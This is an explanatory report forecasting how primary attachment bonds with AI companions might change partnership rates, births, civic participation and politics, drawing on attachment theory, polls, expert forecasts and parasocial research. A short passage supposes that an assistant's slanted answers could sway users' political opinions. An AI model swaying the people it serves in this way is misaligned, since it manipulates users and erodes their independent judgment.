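# How Widespread Primary Bonds with AI Systems Could Affect Marriage, Births, Civic Life and Politics

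## What a primary bond with an AI is, and how its effects on society can be forecast

An AI companion is any AI system that a person uses for friendship, emotional support or romance. Some users form a primary bond with the system, meaning they treat it as their closest friend or their partner. If a large share of a country's adults did the same, fewer of them might marry or live with someone, birth rates might fall, clubs and associations might lose members, and the few companies that run the systems might influence what millions of people believe. No such society exists to study, so a forecast has to start from narrower questions that researchers can study now: how many people have a primary bond with an AI, how often it replaces a human partner, and what changes when it does.

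A *primary bond* is a relationship with the person or system someone turns to first for comfort and closeness, and would most mind losing. This is usually the partner for someone in a settled couple, and may be a mother, a sister or an old friend for someone single. It is less clear what it would mean for software to fill this role, or how anyone could tell whether it does.

### Who comes first

The concept of a primary bond comes from attachment theory, which the British psychoanalyst John Bowlby developed to explain why infants cry, cling and search when a parent leaves. According to the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, Bowlby proposed that natural selection had favoured infants who kept a protective adult close. Children play and explore when that adult is near and attentive, but otherwise become anxious and try to restore contact. In 1987 the psychologists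 Hazan and Shaver argued that the bond between adult lovers depends on the same system, and later researchers extended the idea to friends, siblings, pets and God.

*Attachment networks in young adults* (Carli, Alì and colleagues, 2024) lists four functions that such a bond serves at any age. People seek closeness to the other, turn to the other for comfort under stress (a "safe haven"), and feel distress when separated. They also use the relationship as a "secure base", which gives them the confidence to go off and try unfamiliar things.

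Researchers identify a person's primary figure mostly by asking. In the WHO-TO questionnaire (short for "who to turn to"), people name, for example, the person they most like to spend time with, the person they would count on for advice, and the person they dislike being away from. Carli and colleagues used twelve such questions, three for each of four attachment functions, and let respondents list up to five people in order. The first name earns five points and the fifth earns one, for a maximum of 15 per function. The primary figure is the person with the highest total. A "full-blown" attachment is defined separately, as at least 8 points on each of the four functions.

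Suppose a man's AI companion scores 15 for closeness, 15 for comfort, 12 for distress at separation and 4 as a secure base, while his mother scores 6, 8, 9 and 15. The AI is his primary figure, with 46 points to her 38, although he hardly relies on it as a secure base and the attachment is not full-blown. If he had nobody else to list, the AI would rank first with far fewer points. The ranking doesn't measure how strong a bond is, so a very isolated person can put an AI first almost by default.

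Attachment functions usually pass to a new figure one at a time. In *Attachment Networks in Committed Couples*, Carli, Anzelmo and colleagues (2019) write that as people grow up, closeness moves from parents to peers first, then seeking comfort and feeling distress at separation, and the secure base last. An AI that someone now turns to with late-night worries may still be far from becoming their primary attachment figure.

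*All You Need Is Love* (Tian and Freeman, 2024) used a diagram instead of a ranking. People drag icons for their five most important relationships onto a target, and the distance from the centre shows how close they want each person when they feel insecure or vulnerable. Each icon is placed independently, so the diagram can show ties, and some people do have two figures in equal first place. An earlier diagram asked people to judge closeness to their "core self", which tended to inflate friends' scores because respondents were sometimes thinking more of intimacy and good company than of whom they need when things go wrong. Survey questions about how close people feel to a chatbot are prone to the same error.

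In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) asked users of generative AI such as ChatGPT six WHO-TO questions. They counted the AI as serving a function if a user picked it for either of the two questions about that function. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an AI serves a function at all, but it cannot establish whether the user turns to the AI first. Someone who goes to ChatGPT for advice and to a husband for everything else would still count as having an AI safe haven.

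Researchers disagree over whether "attachment" is the right word. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion apps show all four markers, but concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, apply a much stricter test to artificial agents, based on the criteria of Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth. She held that an emotional bond had to last, concern one particular figure whom no other could replace, matter emotionally, create a wish for contact and make forced separation painful. She counted such a bond as an attachment only if the person also sought security from the figure and used it as a base for exploring. Heavy use and questionnaire answers about feeling close do not establish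 this. Khan and Blagrove want behavioural and physiological evidence that a person under stress goes to the agent, prefers it to an available alternative and calms down in its presence.

That standard is right for a claim about psychology, but it is stricter than a forecast needs, because marriage rates depend on what people do. If a woman stops looking for a partner because her evenings with an AI feel like enough, there is one fewer couple, whether or not her stress hormones ever responded to the AI. The strict view does suggest that some reported bonds are weak and will end when a promising human partner comes along. Estimates of how often AI bonds displace human ones should account for that possibility.

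### Use, attachment and the closest bond

Companionship use means any use of AI for company, emotional support or romance. A student who chats with an invented character on the bus home, and would be just as happy chatting with a different one, is using AI for companionship but isn't attached to the character. A widow who talks to the same AI every evening, and was upset for days after an update changed its manner, is attached to it. But it isn't her primary bond, because she rings her daughter when she has a fall. A man has a primary bond with his AI if he tells it before anyone else that he has lost his job, and would rather lose any of his friends than lose it.

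Nearly everyone with a primary bond to an AI is also a companionship user, but many companionship users have no such bond, so a forecast that starts from their number will come out far too high. Hours of use are no better as a guide. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a central role in someone's emotional life. Dependence doesn't necessarily indicate a bond either. Lakhan (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, separates reliance on a particular perceived relationship from reliance on what the AI can do. A programmer who cannot work without an AI assistant depends on it, but he has no bond with it if an equally capable replacement would satisfy him.

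Some definitions also count the displacement of human contact as part of the bond, so they can't be used to estimate whether AI bonds cause it, which is an open question. In *Human-AI attachment*, Shu, Lai and He (2026) sort existing definitions by what researchers compare the AI to. Researchers who think of it as a product measure how far it supports the user's sense of self. Those who compare it to a pet measure how far it substitutes for human relationships, along with the social standing the user gives it. Those who start from human attachment measure its use as a safe haven and secure base. The definition modelled on pets is unsuitable for estimating displacement because a high scorer has by definition replaced some human contact. The AI Attachment Scale, which Lakhan describes, has the same problem in one of its three parts, "social substitution".

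### What makes such a bond possible

People have long formed one-sided attachments to singers and fictional characters (parasocial relationships), but an AI can "talk back", as *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes. It can also remember, or appear to remember, a user's sister by name and last week's argument with her. According to *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this continuity lets users build long-term commitments as elaborate as a virtual marriage. Users can also talk to the AI at any hour, with very little effort and no fear of rejection. Bowlby counted tiredness, illness and unfamiliar surroundings among the conditions that make people seek comfort. A distressed user at three in the morning is tired and alone, as Khan and Blagrove remark, and may have only the AI to turn to.

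De Freitas compares objects, celebrities, pets, humans and AI companions on seven features that might strengthen attachment. Only AI companions have all seven, at least to some degree. Humans lack two, because they judge and are not always available. The comparison is De Freitas's own classification, not a measurement, and it does not include touch. Yang and Oshio point out that a chatbot cannot hug anyone. They add that it cannot choose to leave, which may spare users some anxiety but also make the bond feel less authentic.

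The provider (the company that runs the system) can still take it away. A woman four months into a romance with an AI told Pang and colleagues, "I trembled lest I lose him to the edicts of the platform".

People form these bonds with two kinds of AI system. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are built for them, with warm replies, no task to finish and a design that encourages a long relationship. General assistants such as ChatGPT are built to help with tasks, but Lakhan describes how one can take on a familiar identity through repeated conversations, a consistent persona and an apparent memory of earlier exchanges. De Freitas uses the term "AI companion" only for the apps. A forecast needs a wider definition that includes general assistants, because the effect of a bond on the marriage rate doesn't depend on which kind of product it is with.

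### From bonds to partnerships, births and votes

The forecast is a chain of estimates, and it begins with two numbers. The bonded share, *b*, is the share of adults aged 20 to 39 whose primary bond is with an AI. The displacement rate, *d*, is the share of those bonded people who would have had a human partner without the AI and have none because of it. Multiplying them gives the fall in the partnered share, the proportion of adults (here in the same age group) who are married or live with a partner:

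fall in partnered share = *b* × *d*

If, for illustration, *b* is 10% and *d* is 20%, then 2 in every 100 adults aged 20 to 39 have no partner because of AI, and a partnered share that would have been 50% is 48%. People who confide mainly in an AI but keep a spouse, or who would have stayed single anyway, count toward *b* but not *d*.

The formula assumes that when people form a primary bond with an AI instead of marrying, those they would have married find other partners. If they don't, the fall is larger, and could be up to twice as large.

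The share of people who live with a partner affects the number of births, because people who do have more children than people who do not. It also affects later outcomes, such as how many people reach old age without a spouse to look after them. Primary bonds with AIs affect civic life partly through partnership, since couples and parents have ties to schools and neighbourhoods that single people often lack. They also affect it directly, because an evening spent with an AI is unavailable for activities such as choir practice, whether or not the person has a partner.

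Political influence has to be calculated separately, without *d*. It depends on how many people talk with a given system, whether its answers lean in one direction, and how much those conversations change opinions. A close bond might make someone easier to persuade, but it is not necessary. An assistant could influence a happily married man who asks it about a ballot measure, while a woman who has given up dating for an AI that never discusses politics would not be exposed to that influence.

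None of these links has a well-established value, so it makes sense to calculate the chain three times, with low, middle and high values, and to separate the values based on evidence from those that are assumed. Errors multiply, so if *b* and *d* are each double their true values, the result will be four times too high.

### Selection

The most serious forecasting error is to mistake selection for an effect of AI companions. Selection means that people who are already lonely or single tend to take up AI companions. Pang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people with weaker social networks are more likely to seek company from chatbots. Lakhan warns that existing distress or lack of support could cause both reliance on an AI and the poor outcomes that seem to come from it.

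In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, half are single and half are partnered, and AI has no effect on who finds a partner. Single people like AI companions more, so 20% of them form a primary bond with one, compared with 5% of partnered people. The result looks like this.

| | Single | Partnered | Total | Share single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary bond with an AI | 100 | 25 | 125 | 80% |
| No such bond | 400 | 475 | 875 | 46% |

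A researcher who surveyed these people would find that the bonded were 34 percentage points more likely to be single than the rest. If the researcher treated that gap as the displacement rate and multiplied it by the bonded share of 12.5%, they would report that AI had cut the partnered share by 4.3 points, or 43 people in this group of 1,000, when it had not cut it at all.

Selection also limits how high *d* can be. If 80% of bonded people would have been single anyway, the AI can have displaced a partner for at most 20% of them. If AI companions spread from lonely people to those who would otherwise have paired off, *b* and the highest possible *d* would rise together, and a displacement rate measured in the early years would be too low for later ones. Adoption might also stall once most lonely people have a companion, and a projection of *b* from early growth would then be too high.

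Existing differences between people can also be mistaken for effects of AI on births, civic life and politics. Single people have fewer children, with or without AI. Lonely people may join fewer clubs. Users who pick a chatbot whose opinions resemble their own will agree with it even if it has never changed anyone's mind.

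## How many people have such bonds now, and how many may by 2040

The large polls on AI companionship measure, for instance, whether someone has ever used a chatbot for company or flirted with one. They do not cover whom people turn to first for comfort, so none of them measures the bonded share. The results for American adults range from 4% to 28%, mostly because the questions differ and partly because pollsters find respondents in different ways.

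### Why the answers run from 4% to 28%

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports the lowest figure, with 4% of adults saying they ever use a chatbot for companionship. It also reports that 10% use one for emotional support or advice. The highest figure comes from Vantage Point, a counselling firm in Texas. The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a 'romantic relationship'* reports that 28% of the firm's respondents said they had had an "intimate or romantic relationship" with an AI chatbot.

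Other pollsters asked different questions. Verasight asked about feelings in *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, Talker Research asked about flirting, and Elon University asked about a long list of personal uses in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). YouGov's *Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship* (2025) covers what people can imagine, so it cannot show how many bonds exist.

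| Pollster | Date | Respondents | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | The same adults | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Verasight | November 2025 | 1,000 adults | Ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot | 6% |
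| Talker Research | July 2026 | 2,000 adults online | Ever had a flirty or romantic conversation with a chatbot | 11% |
| Elon University | May 2026 | 4,031 internet users | Used AI in the past six months for any of seven personal purposes | 27% |
| Vantage Point, in The Independent | 2025 | 1,012 adults | Had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot | 28% |
| YouGov | October 2025 | 5,484 adults | Could ever have a romantic relationship with an AI companion | 81% gave one answer, presumably no |

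Elon's 27% is compatible with Pew's 4% because Elon counted anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves. Two thirds of the people it calls companion users had used it for entertainment. Someone who once asked ChatGPT for a funny poem would qualify. Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with the help of an AI, also argues that the number is correct but measures something much broader than whether people have AI companions.

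Elon's more detailed results are closer to Pew's. Among the companion users it surveyed, 20% turn to AI when they feel lonely, which is about 5% of all adults who use the internet. Romantic chat is less common, at 9% of companion users, or a little over 2% of adult internet users.

Vantage Point's 28% is harder to defend. Its respondents could describe an AI as many things, including a work colleague or a personal trainer, and 54% claimed a relationship of some kind. Amazon's Alexa was the third most common partner in these relationships and Apple's Siri the fourth. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots?* points out that this was the firm's first published research, that it used the online tool SurveyMonkey, and that one respondent who had "sexual chats" with an AI did not consider them a relationship. Gizmodo compares the 28% with a survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey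 Institute, in which 16% of adults had interacted with AI as a romantic companion. Such an interaction requires much less than a relationship does, so Vantage Point's figure should be the lower of the two.

Online polls also tend to exaggerate how common rare things are, because some people click through the questions without reading them. Suppose that 2% of a population has a romance with an AI, and that 100 people in a sample of 1,000 answer carelessly, half of them ticking "yes". The poll would count 18 true cases among the 900 careful respondents and add 50 careless "yes" answers, for a total of nearly 7%. If the true figure were 50%, the same carelessness would not change the result. A poll can therefore measure ChatGPT use accurately and still greatly overstate how many people are in love with it.

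Pew's survey is the best guide to how many people use AI for companionship. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, drew on a standing panel that Pew recruits by random sampling, so people could not join because the subject appealed to them. Verasight recruits partly at random and partly through online targeting. Elon's respondents came from YouGov's online panel, and Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, describe how YouGov matched and weighted them by characteristics such as age, education and past vote. Weighting can correct for having too few pensioners, but it helps less if people who join online panels are unusually interested in computers. Elon's survey is still the most useful for learning how companionship users feel about the AI.

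Even good samples can produce different results. In July 2025, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,437 adults from a randomly recruited panel (AP-NORC, 2025). It found that 16% had used AI for companionship at some point and 6% did so every day. Seven months later, Pew found that only 4% ever did so, which is lower than even AP-NORC's daily figure. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap between 16% and 4%.

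The gap between the two surveys is most likely due to wording. AP-NORC let respondents decide what companionship meant. Pew offered emotional support as a separate answer, which some people may have chosen instead of companionship. If nobody gave Pew both answers, the two groups would total 14%, close to AP-NORC's 16%. So a few per cent of Americans probably call their own behaviour "companionship" when they have an alternative, and three or four times as many do when they have none.

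### Teenagers, and the United Kingdom

People who will be 20 to 39 in 2040 are between 6 and 25 now, so polls of adults miss most of them. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these respondents, who will be 29 to 36 in 2040, 33% had used AI as a companion.

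Few of them can have an AI as their only close tie, because about 93% reported at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% were all AI users, 26 of the 33 percentage points, or nearly four in five users, would also have a close friend. Those users could still have a primary bond with the AI, since a person can have a good friend and confide in a chatbot first.

The 33% is also an average across countries that differ widely. Young people in the United States, Canada and Britain were the least interested in AI of any kind, with 20% using it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy. Ratings of AI friendships varied even more. Almost half of the young Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with only 12% of the young Poles with AI friends. An estimate of the bonded share in one country may therefore not apply to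 another.

British adults gave a similar figure when asked a broader question. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* reports a survey by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which 33% had used AI for "emotional purposes" over the past year. About 4% did so every day, and only 5% had used a bot designed as a friend or romantic partner. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* gives the sample as 2,028 people and adds that general assistants such as ChatGPT accounted for nearly six in ten of the emotional uses. eWeek's word "therapy" is too narrow, because "emotional purposes" also covers things like complaining to ChatGPT about a boss.

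*UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, a separate survey from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that almost a third of regular users of language models had used them for personal and emotional support. That is similar to the AI Security Institute's figure, but the share of all adults would be lower because this figure leaves out people who seldom or never use the models.

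### Age, sex and partners

Age makes the largest difference. The Pew rows below are from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

| Share of each age group | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship (Pew Research Center) | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center) | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Any of seven personal purposes (Elon University) | 36% | 38% | 17% | 14% |

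Use falls steeply after 50 on every measure. People under 30 are much more likely than those aged 30 to 49 to use AI for emotional support, but only slightly more likely to use it for companionship. Talker Research found a much steeper decline with age for flirting, from 27% of Generation Z to 16% of millennials and 2% of baby boomers. The bonded share covers ages 20 to 39, which overlaps the two age groups with the heaviest use, so a national average will understate it. In Pew's survey, adults under 50 use AI for companionship at about one and a half times the national rate.

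Men use AI this way somewhat more than women do, by 30% to 24% in Elon's survey. The gap is wider for romance. In a Talker Research survey, 15% of men and 8% of women said they had had a flirty conversation with a chatbot.

Researchers have analysed 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the best-known online community for people with AI partners, which is hosted on Reddit. Gizmodo cites their finding that only 6.5% of people in a relationship with a chatbot had intended it to be romantic. If that is right, many people form these bonds unintentionally while using an assistant for something else, and a poll of those who went looking for an AI partner would miss them. But the posts can only illustrate how bonds form, not show how common they are or who has them. One enthusiast can write dozens of posts, a contented or embarrassed user may write none, and nobody has to mention their age, their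 marriage or how the relationship began. A post that leaves out the writer's original intention shouldn't count as evidence that there was none. The forum's name also attracts a particular kind of member.

Relationship status matters more for the forecast than sex does, because someone who already lives with a partner can count toward the bonded share without lowering the partnered share. Press reports in 2026, including one in Deseret News (2026), said that one in seven young adults who are dating, engaged or married also has a secret and frequent romantic attachment to a chatbot. The figure comes from *Secret Soulmates*, a report by Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) for Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. It is based on a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30.

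About 15% of respondents regularly interacted with chatbots that simulate a romantic partner, though this figure measures use rather than attachment. According to the summary in Leodex's *Study*, about half of these regular users, or roughly one in fourteen respondents, had hidden some or all of their use from their partner. The same summary puts regular use among married respondents at more than 17%, slightly above the figure for the whole sample.

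That married figure is surprising, but it doesn't show that marriage offers no protection against an AI rival. As the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* explains, the survey covered only people in committed relationships, so there are no single respondents to compare them with. The 15% is also hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that 7% of all adults under 30 *ever* use a chatbot for companionship. Some of the difference may come from people who roleplay or create sexual content with a chatbot but wouldn't call it companionship, and some may come from careless answers. Leodex mentions a Gallup and Harvard Business Review finding that about one in ten adults aged 18 to 28 used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend at least once a month.

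Vantage Point's survey found a similar pattern, though its evidence is limited. Of respondents who reported an intimate relationship with an AI, 53% were also in a committed relationship with a person. Together, these surveys make it unlikely that nearly everyone with an AI romance is single, but they don't establish the exact share who are.

### An estimate for today

Some of Elon's questions come close to the two parts of the definition, turning to someone first and minding their loss most, though none of this gives a value for *b*. Of the companion users Elon surveyed, 11% said they would rather have a conversation with AI than with friends and family, and 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. 31% considered the AI a friend.

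Multiplied by the 27% of internet users who qualify as companion users, these come to the following shares of all adults online:

| Answer | Share of companion users | Share of adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the AI a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Would miss it a lot | 24% | 6% |
| Would rather talk with AI than with friends or family | 11% | 3% |

People can consider an AI a friend, or miss it, without it being their closest bond. The last row, at about 3% of adults online, is therefore the best stand-in for a primary bond. Those under 50 use AI more for companionship, so applying the same 11% to them would give about 4%. That assumes younger users are as likely as older users to prefer AI to people, which Elon's published totals don't show.

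An earlier survey produced almost the same figure. The Wheatley Institute's *Virtual Valentines?* (2025) found that nearly one in five of 3,000 Americans had chatted with an AI romantic partner, and that 21% of those users preferred talking to an AI companion over real people. Those users make up about 4% of everyone surveyed. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both surveys asked nearly the same question about preference and careless answers would push both results upwards.

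A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, cited by Gizmodo, found much lower numbers. It surveyed 2,000 adults under 40, almost exactly the age group that matters here. Only 1% said they already had an AI companion, although 7% were open to a romantic partnership with one.

The true figure could be higher than people admit. Shimabukuro describes Stanford research that compared what Character.AI users reported with their chat logs. Fewer than 12% said companionship was their main reason for using the service, but users sought emotional or social support in over 80% of the chats they donated. They may not recognise this as companionship, or may not like the word. The finding shows how much companionship use a survey can miss, but it is weaker evidence about primary bonds. Someone who would be distraught to lose an AI probably knows it, and users of one companion service who agree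 to share their chats are not typical of adults in general. Embarrassment is a better reason to suspect an undercount, since people who hide a chatbot from their spouse may also hide it from a pollster.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that 1% to 4% of American adults aged 20 to 39 have such a bond today. The evidence is indirect, and the lower half of the range seems more likely because people wrongly counted as having a bond probably outnumber those who conceal one in online surveys. The calculations below use 2%.

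### What the experts expect

No pollster has yet asked comparable samples the same question about companionship for several years, so current growth can't be projected to 2040. Chatbot use in general is rising fast. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults now use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. But people who start later may want practical help, such as recipes, rather than companionship.

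The most careful forecast comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excelled in forecasting contests. One question was what share of American adults "will self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily" by the start of 2028, 2031 and 2041. The forecasters saw AP-NORC's 6% as the baseline.

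| Daily companionship use | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Middle half of experts' central forecasts | 8–15% | 11–25% | 16–40% |
| Typical expert's own middle range | 7–15% | 10–25% | 15–45% |

The median expert expected use to grow by nearly 20% a year until 2030 and by about 7% a year after that. A tenth of the experts expected more than 60% of adults to be daily users by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers, while the median member of the public expected 20%. The last row shows how unsure each forecaster was. A typical expert saw a one in four chance that the 2040 figure would be below 15%, and the same chance that it would be above 45%.

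Forecasters also explained their reasoning. Those with high forecasts pointed to widespread loneliness, to systems that will remember more and respond more skilfully, and to children growing up with talking machines. One modelled their forecast on Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Those with low forecasts thought that most people would find an AI's company unfulfilling or be ashamed to rely on it. They also expected the novelty to fade, and they expected regulation in response to recent suicides possibly linked to AI companions. One forecaster noted that about a quarter of American adults go to therapy and took this as the likely size of the market.

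Neither comparison is very good. Facebook became more useful to each person as their friends joined, but an AI companion doesn't become better company when other people have one. Therapy is expensive and requires appointments, so its popularity is weak evidence of demand for something cheap and available at any hour. The argument from childhood habits is stronger, because everyone who will be 20 to 39 in 2040 is 25 or younger now, and most of them will have grown up with chatbots. But it fails if most people who talk to chatbots at 19 stop by 30, and the surveys are too recent to show whether young users will keep the habit as they age.

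Some of the developments behind a high forecast would raise daily use without creating many bonds. Several experts expected AI in glasses, cars and kitchens to turn companionship into a series of small exchanges through the day. A man who jokes with his car on the way to work would be a daily user, though his closest relationship might not be with an AI. The forecast counts daily companionship use, however little the AI matters to the user. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes this distinction less clear by restating the forecast as the share of adults who will use "an AI companion" every day, which sounds like a settled relationship with one particular character.

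The 6% baseline for daily use also looks too high. If Pew is right that only 4% of adults ever use chatbots for companionship, the daily share can't have been 6%. The later British figure of 4% a day covers all emotional purposes, not just companionship, and Elon's results imply that only about 5% of adults online had turned to AI out of loneliness at any time in six months. Experts who expected fivefold growth would have forecast 30% from a baseline of 6%, but 15% from a baseline of 3%.

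Whether the forecast comes true may also depend on which poll is used to judge it. Murphy and colleagues will accept a national poll that asks about companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships, which is broader than the "companionship" in the headline question. AP-NORC and Pew have already shown how much such a difference in wording can change the result, so the forecast could come true because of wording alone.

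The experts may also be too cautious. Murphy and colleagues note that in an earlier forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025. If AI companions improve faster than the panel expects, people may take to them sooner. But the low forecasts are based mostly on what people want from one another, which faster technical progress would not necessarily change.

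### Three values for 2040

The worked example assumes a bonded share of 3%, 10% or 30% in 2040. It assigns them no probabilities, and the middle value is not a best estimate. Each value is roughly three times the one before because the actual share could be several times higher or lower than any single estimate, not just a few percentage points away.

| Scenario | *b* in 2040 | Bonded people per 1,000 adults aged 20–39 | Yearly growth needed from 2% in 2026 | As a proportion of the panel's 30% |
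|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 30 | 3% | One tenth |
| Middle | 10% | 100 | 12% | One third |
| High | 30% | 300 | 21% | All of it |

The low scenario is close to the present. AI companions become better and more common, but most people treat them as Elon's respondents do now. Among those respondents, 11% of companion users prefer the AI's conversation to that of friends and family. In this scenario, one tenth of the panel's daily users would have a primary bond. If the current share is 4%, the low scenario is a slight decline, which could happen if the novelty wore off or governments restricted the products.

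In the middle scenario, one in three daily users puts the AI first. That is a much higher rate than Elon found, but Elon's group includes people who chat to an AI only a few times a year, and daily users should be more attached than those people. The scenario depends on both the growth in use that the panel expects and a real change in how much the AI means to its users.

The high scenario assumes that the bonded share reaches a ceiling of 30%, the panel's figure for daily use. Young adults use AI for companionship more than older adults do. If their rate stayed at about one and a half times the national rate, daily use by 30% of all adults would mean daily use by nearly half of those under 40, and two thirds of these younger users would need to put the AI first. If use were equally common at every age, every daily user would need to have a primary bond, which is not credible. The scenario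 also requires growth to continue for 14 years slightly faster than the panel expects for the next few. A bonded share above 30% is possible, since a tenth of the experts expect daily use to pass 60%, but it would require both an extreme forecast of use and an extreme rate of attachment.

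## What earlier attachments to media figures can and cannot tell us

Even if 30% of people had a primary bond with an AI, the share with human partners would not change if they all kept or found human partners anyway. AI companions are too recent to show how these bonds affect human partnerships over a decade or two. But before 1950, radio and television audiences were already growing attached to people who had never heard of them, and psychologists have long argued over whether such attachments replace human company.

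### Intimacy at a distance

In the late 1940s, Jean King played Lonesome Gal for fifteen minutes a week on the radio station WING in Dayton, Ohio. She spoke as if to one man, and the University of Missouri–Kansas City describes the character as "the virtual girlfriend to everyman".

In 1956, Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl proposed in the journal *Psychiatry* that watching television could be a form of social interaction, which they called "para-social" (Hippel, 2003, *Parasoziale Interaktion*). According to AURA Lab's *Parasocial Interaction*, they had noticed that performers glanced at the camera and chatted as though to a single friend, and that viewers responded as if the friendship were mutual. The friendship was one-sided, since the performer never learned who was watching and the viewer could leave at any moment without hurting anyone.

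Horton and Wohl suggested that isolated or awkward people could use such attachments to make up for missing company, but that for most people the attachments added to an ordinary social life and drew on the same skills as face-to-face friendship. Horton and Wohl thought an attachment unhealthy only if it replaced all of someone's real relationships, or if the person came to believe that the performer loved them back.

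Later researchers treated these as rival accounts. If attachments compensate for missing ties, lonely people should form the strongest ones, whereas sociable people should form them just as readily if attachments add to existing ties. Neither prediction is about whether attachments displace other relationships. A widower who grows fond of a newsreader is compensating for a loss, but his attachment displaces other relationships only if he would have remarried or seen more of his friends without it.

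### Favourite programmes as company

In the best-known experiments on compensation, reported in *Social surrogacy* (2009), Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg tested whether a favourite television programme can provide a sense of belonging. They first asked 701 students how likely they were to do each of 31 solitary activities when lonely. Watching a favourite programme came near the top of the list, according to The Neurocritic's *All I need is a TV show* (2009), and students said they felt less lonely while doing it. They did not say this about watching whatever happened to be on.

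In the second study, 102 students wrote about a fight with someone close to them or, as a neutral task, listed things in their home. They then wrote about watching either a favourite programme or whatever was on. Students who had written about a fight spent more time than the others writing about a favourite programme, but not more time writing about whatever was on. The third study used a similar procedure with 116 people and measured how they felt afterwards. Recalling a fight lowered their mood and self-esteem, but writing about a favourite programme protected them against both effects. In the fourth study, of 222 people, words to do with rejection came to mind less readily after writing about a favourite programme than after writing about background television or an academic success.

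Derrick and colleagues called their results "preliminary evidence", and there are good reasons for caution. Nobody in the experiments watched any television. The Neurocritic also points out that the effect on feelings of rejection, the measure closest to the hypothesis, was only a trend in the third study.

A later experiment, *Can Recalling A Game with Social Surrogates Replenish Belonging?*, did not find the effect with video games. In it, 359 people wrote about a time when someone close had rejected them, then about either a role-playing game with characters they liked or a game without characters, such as Tetris. Average belonging afterwards was 6.37 for games with characters and 6.27 for games without, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) is a unit for comparing effects across scales, and 0.2 SD is usually called small. This is weaker evidence against the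 effect than it looks, because the group who wrote about games without characters felt no more excluded at the end than at the start. Either the rejection essay had not hurt them or they had already recovered, so there may have been no lost belonging for a favourite character to restore.

Even if the television effect is real, it might last only an evening. Stein and colleagues, in *Feeling better…but also less lonely?*, argue that a show can help someone feel connected on a lonely night without changing how lonely they generally are. University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) reports that Derrick and colleagues could not tell whether a programme fulfils the need to belong or only suppresses it. Someone whose need is fulfilled has less reason to look for a partner. If the programme only suppresses the need, the need will return, and the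 person may then go out and meet people or watch more television.

### Who forms these attachments

Lonely and insecure people use media figures for comfort, but so do many others. *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities* (Gabriel, Valenti and Young, 2016) reviews a decade of research on such attachments and finds little support for the idea that the people who rely on media figures are mainly those who struggle to form real bonds.

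People with low self-esteem seem to benefit more than others from attachments to celebrities. In one experiment that Gabriel and colleagues describe, people with low self-esteem felt closer to the person they wanted to be after writing about a favourite celebrity, while people with high self-esteem did not. In another, people with low self-esteem got this benefit from thinking about a celebrity but not a close friend. Gabriel and colleagues attribute the difference to fear of rejection, since a celebrity who has never met them cannot reject them. PsyPost's *People with insecure attachment are more likely to form illusory parasocial relationships* (2021) covers Rain and Mar's similar explanation for why insecurely attached people bond with television characters.

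People drawn to such comfort do not always benefit from it. Gabriel and colleagues found that, among people who had experienced trauma, those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were more interested in favourite shows, foods and celebrities when lonely. But people with significant symptoms felt worse when they thought about one of these in the laboratory, while trauma survivors without the disorder felt more connected.

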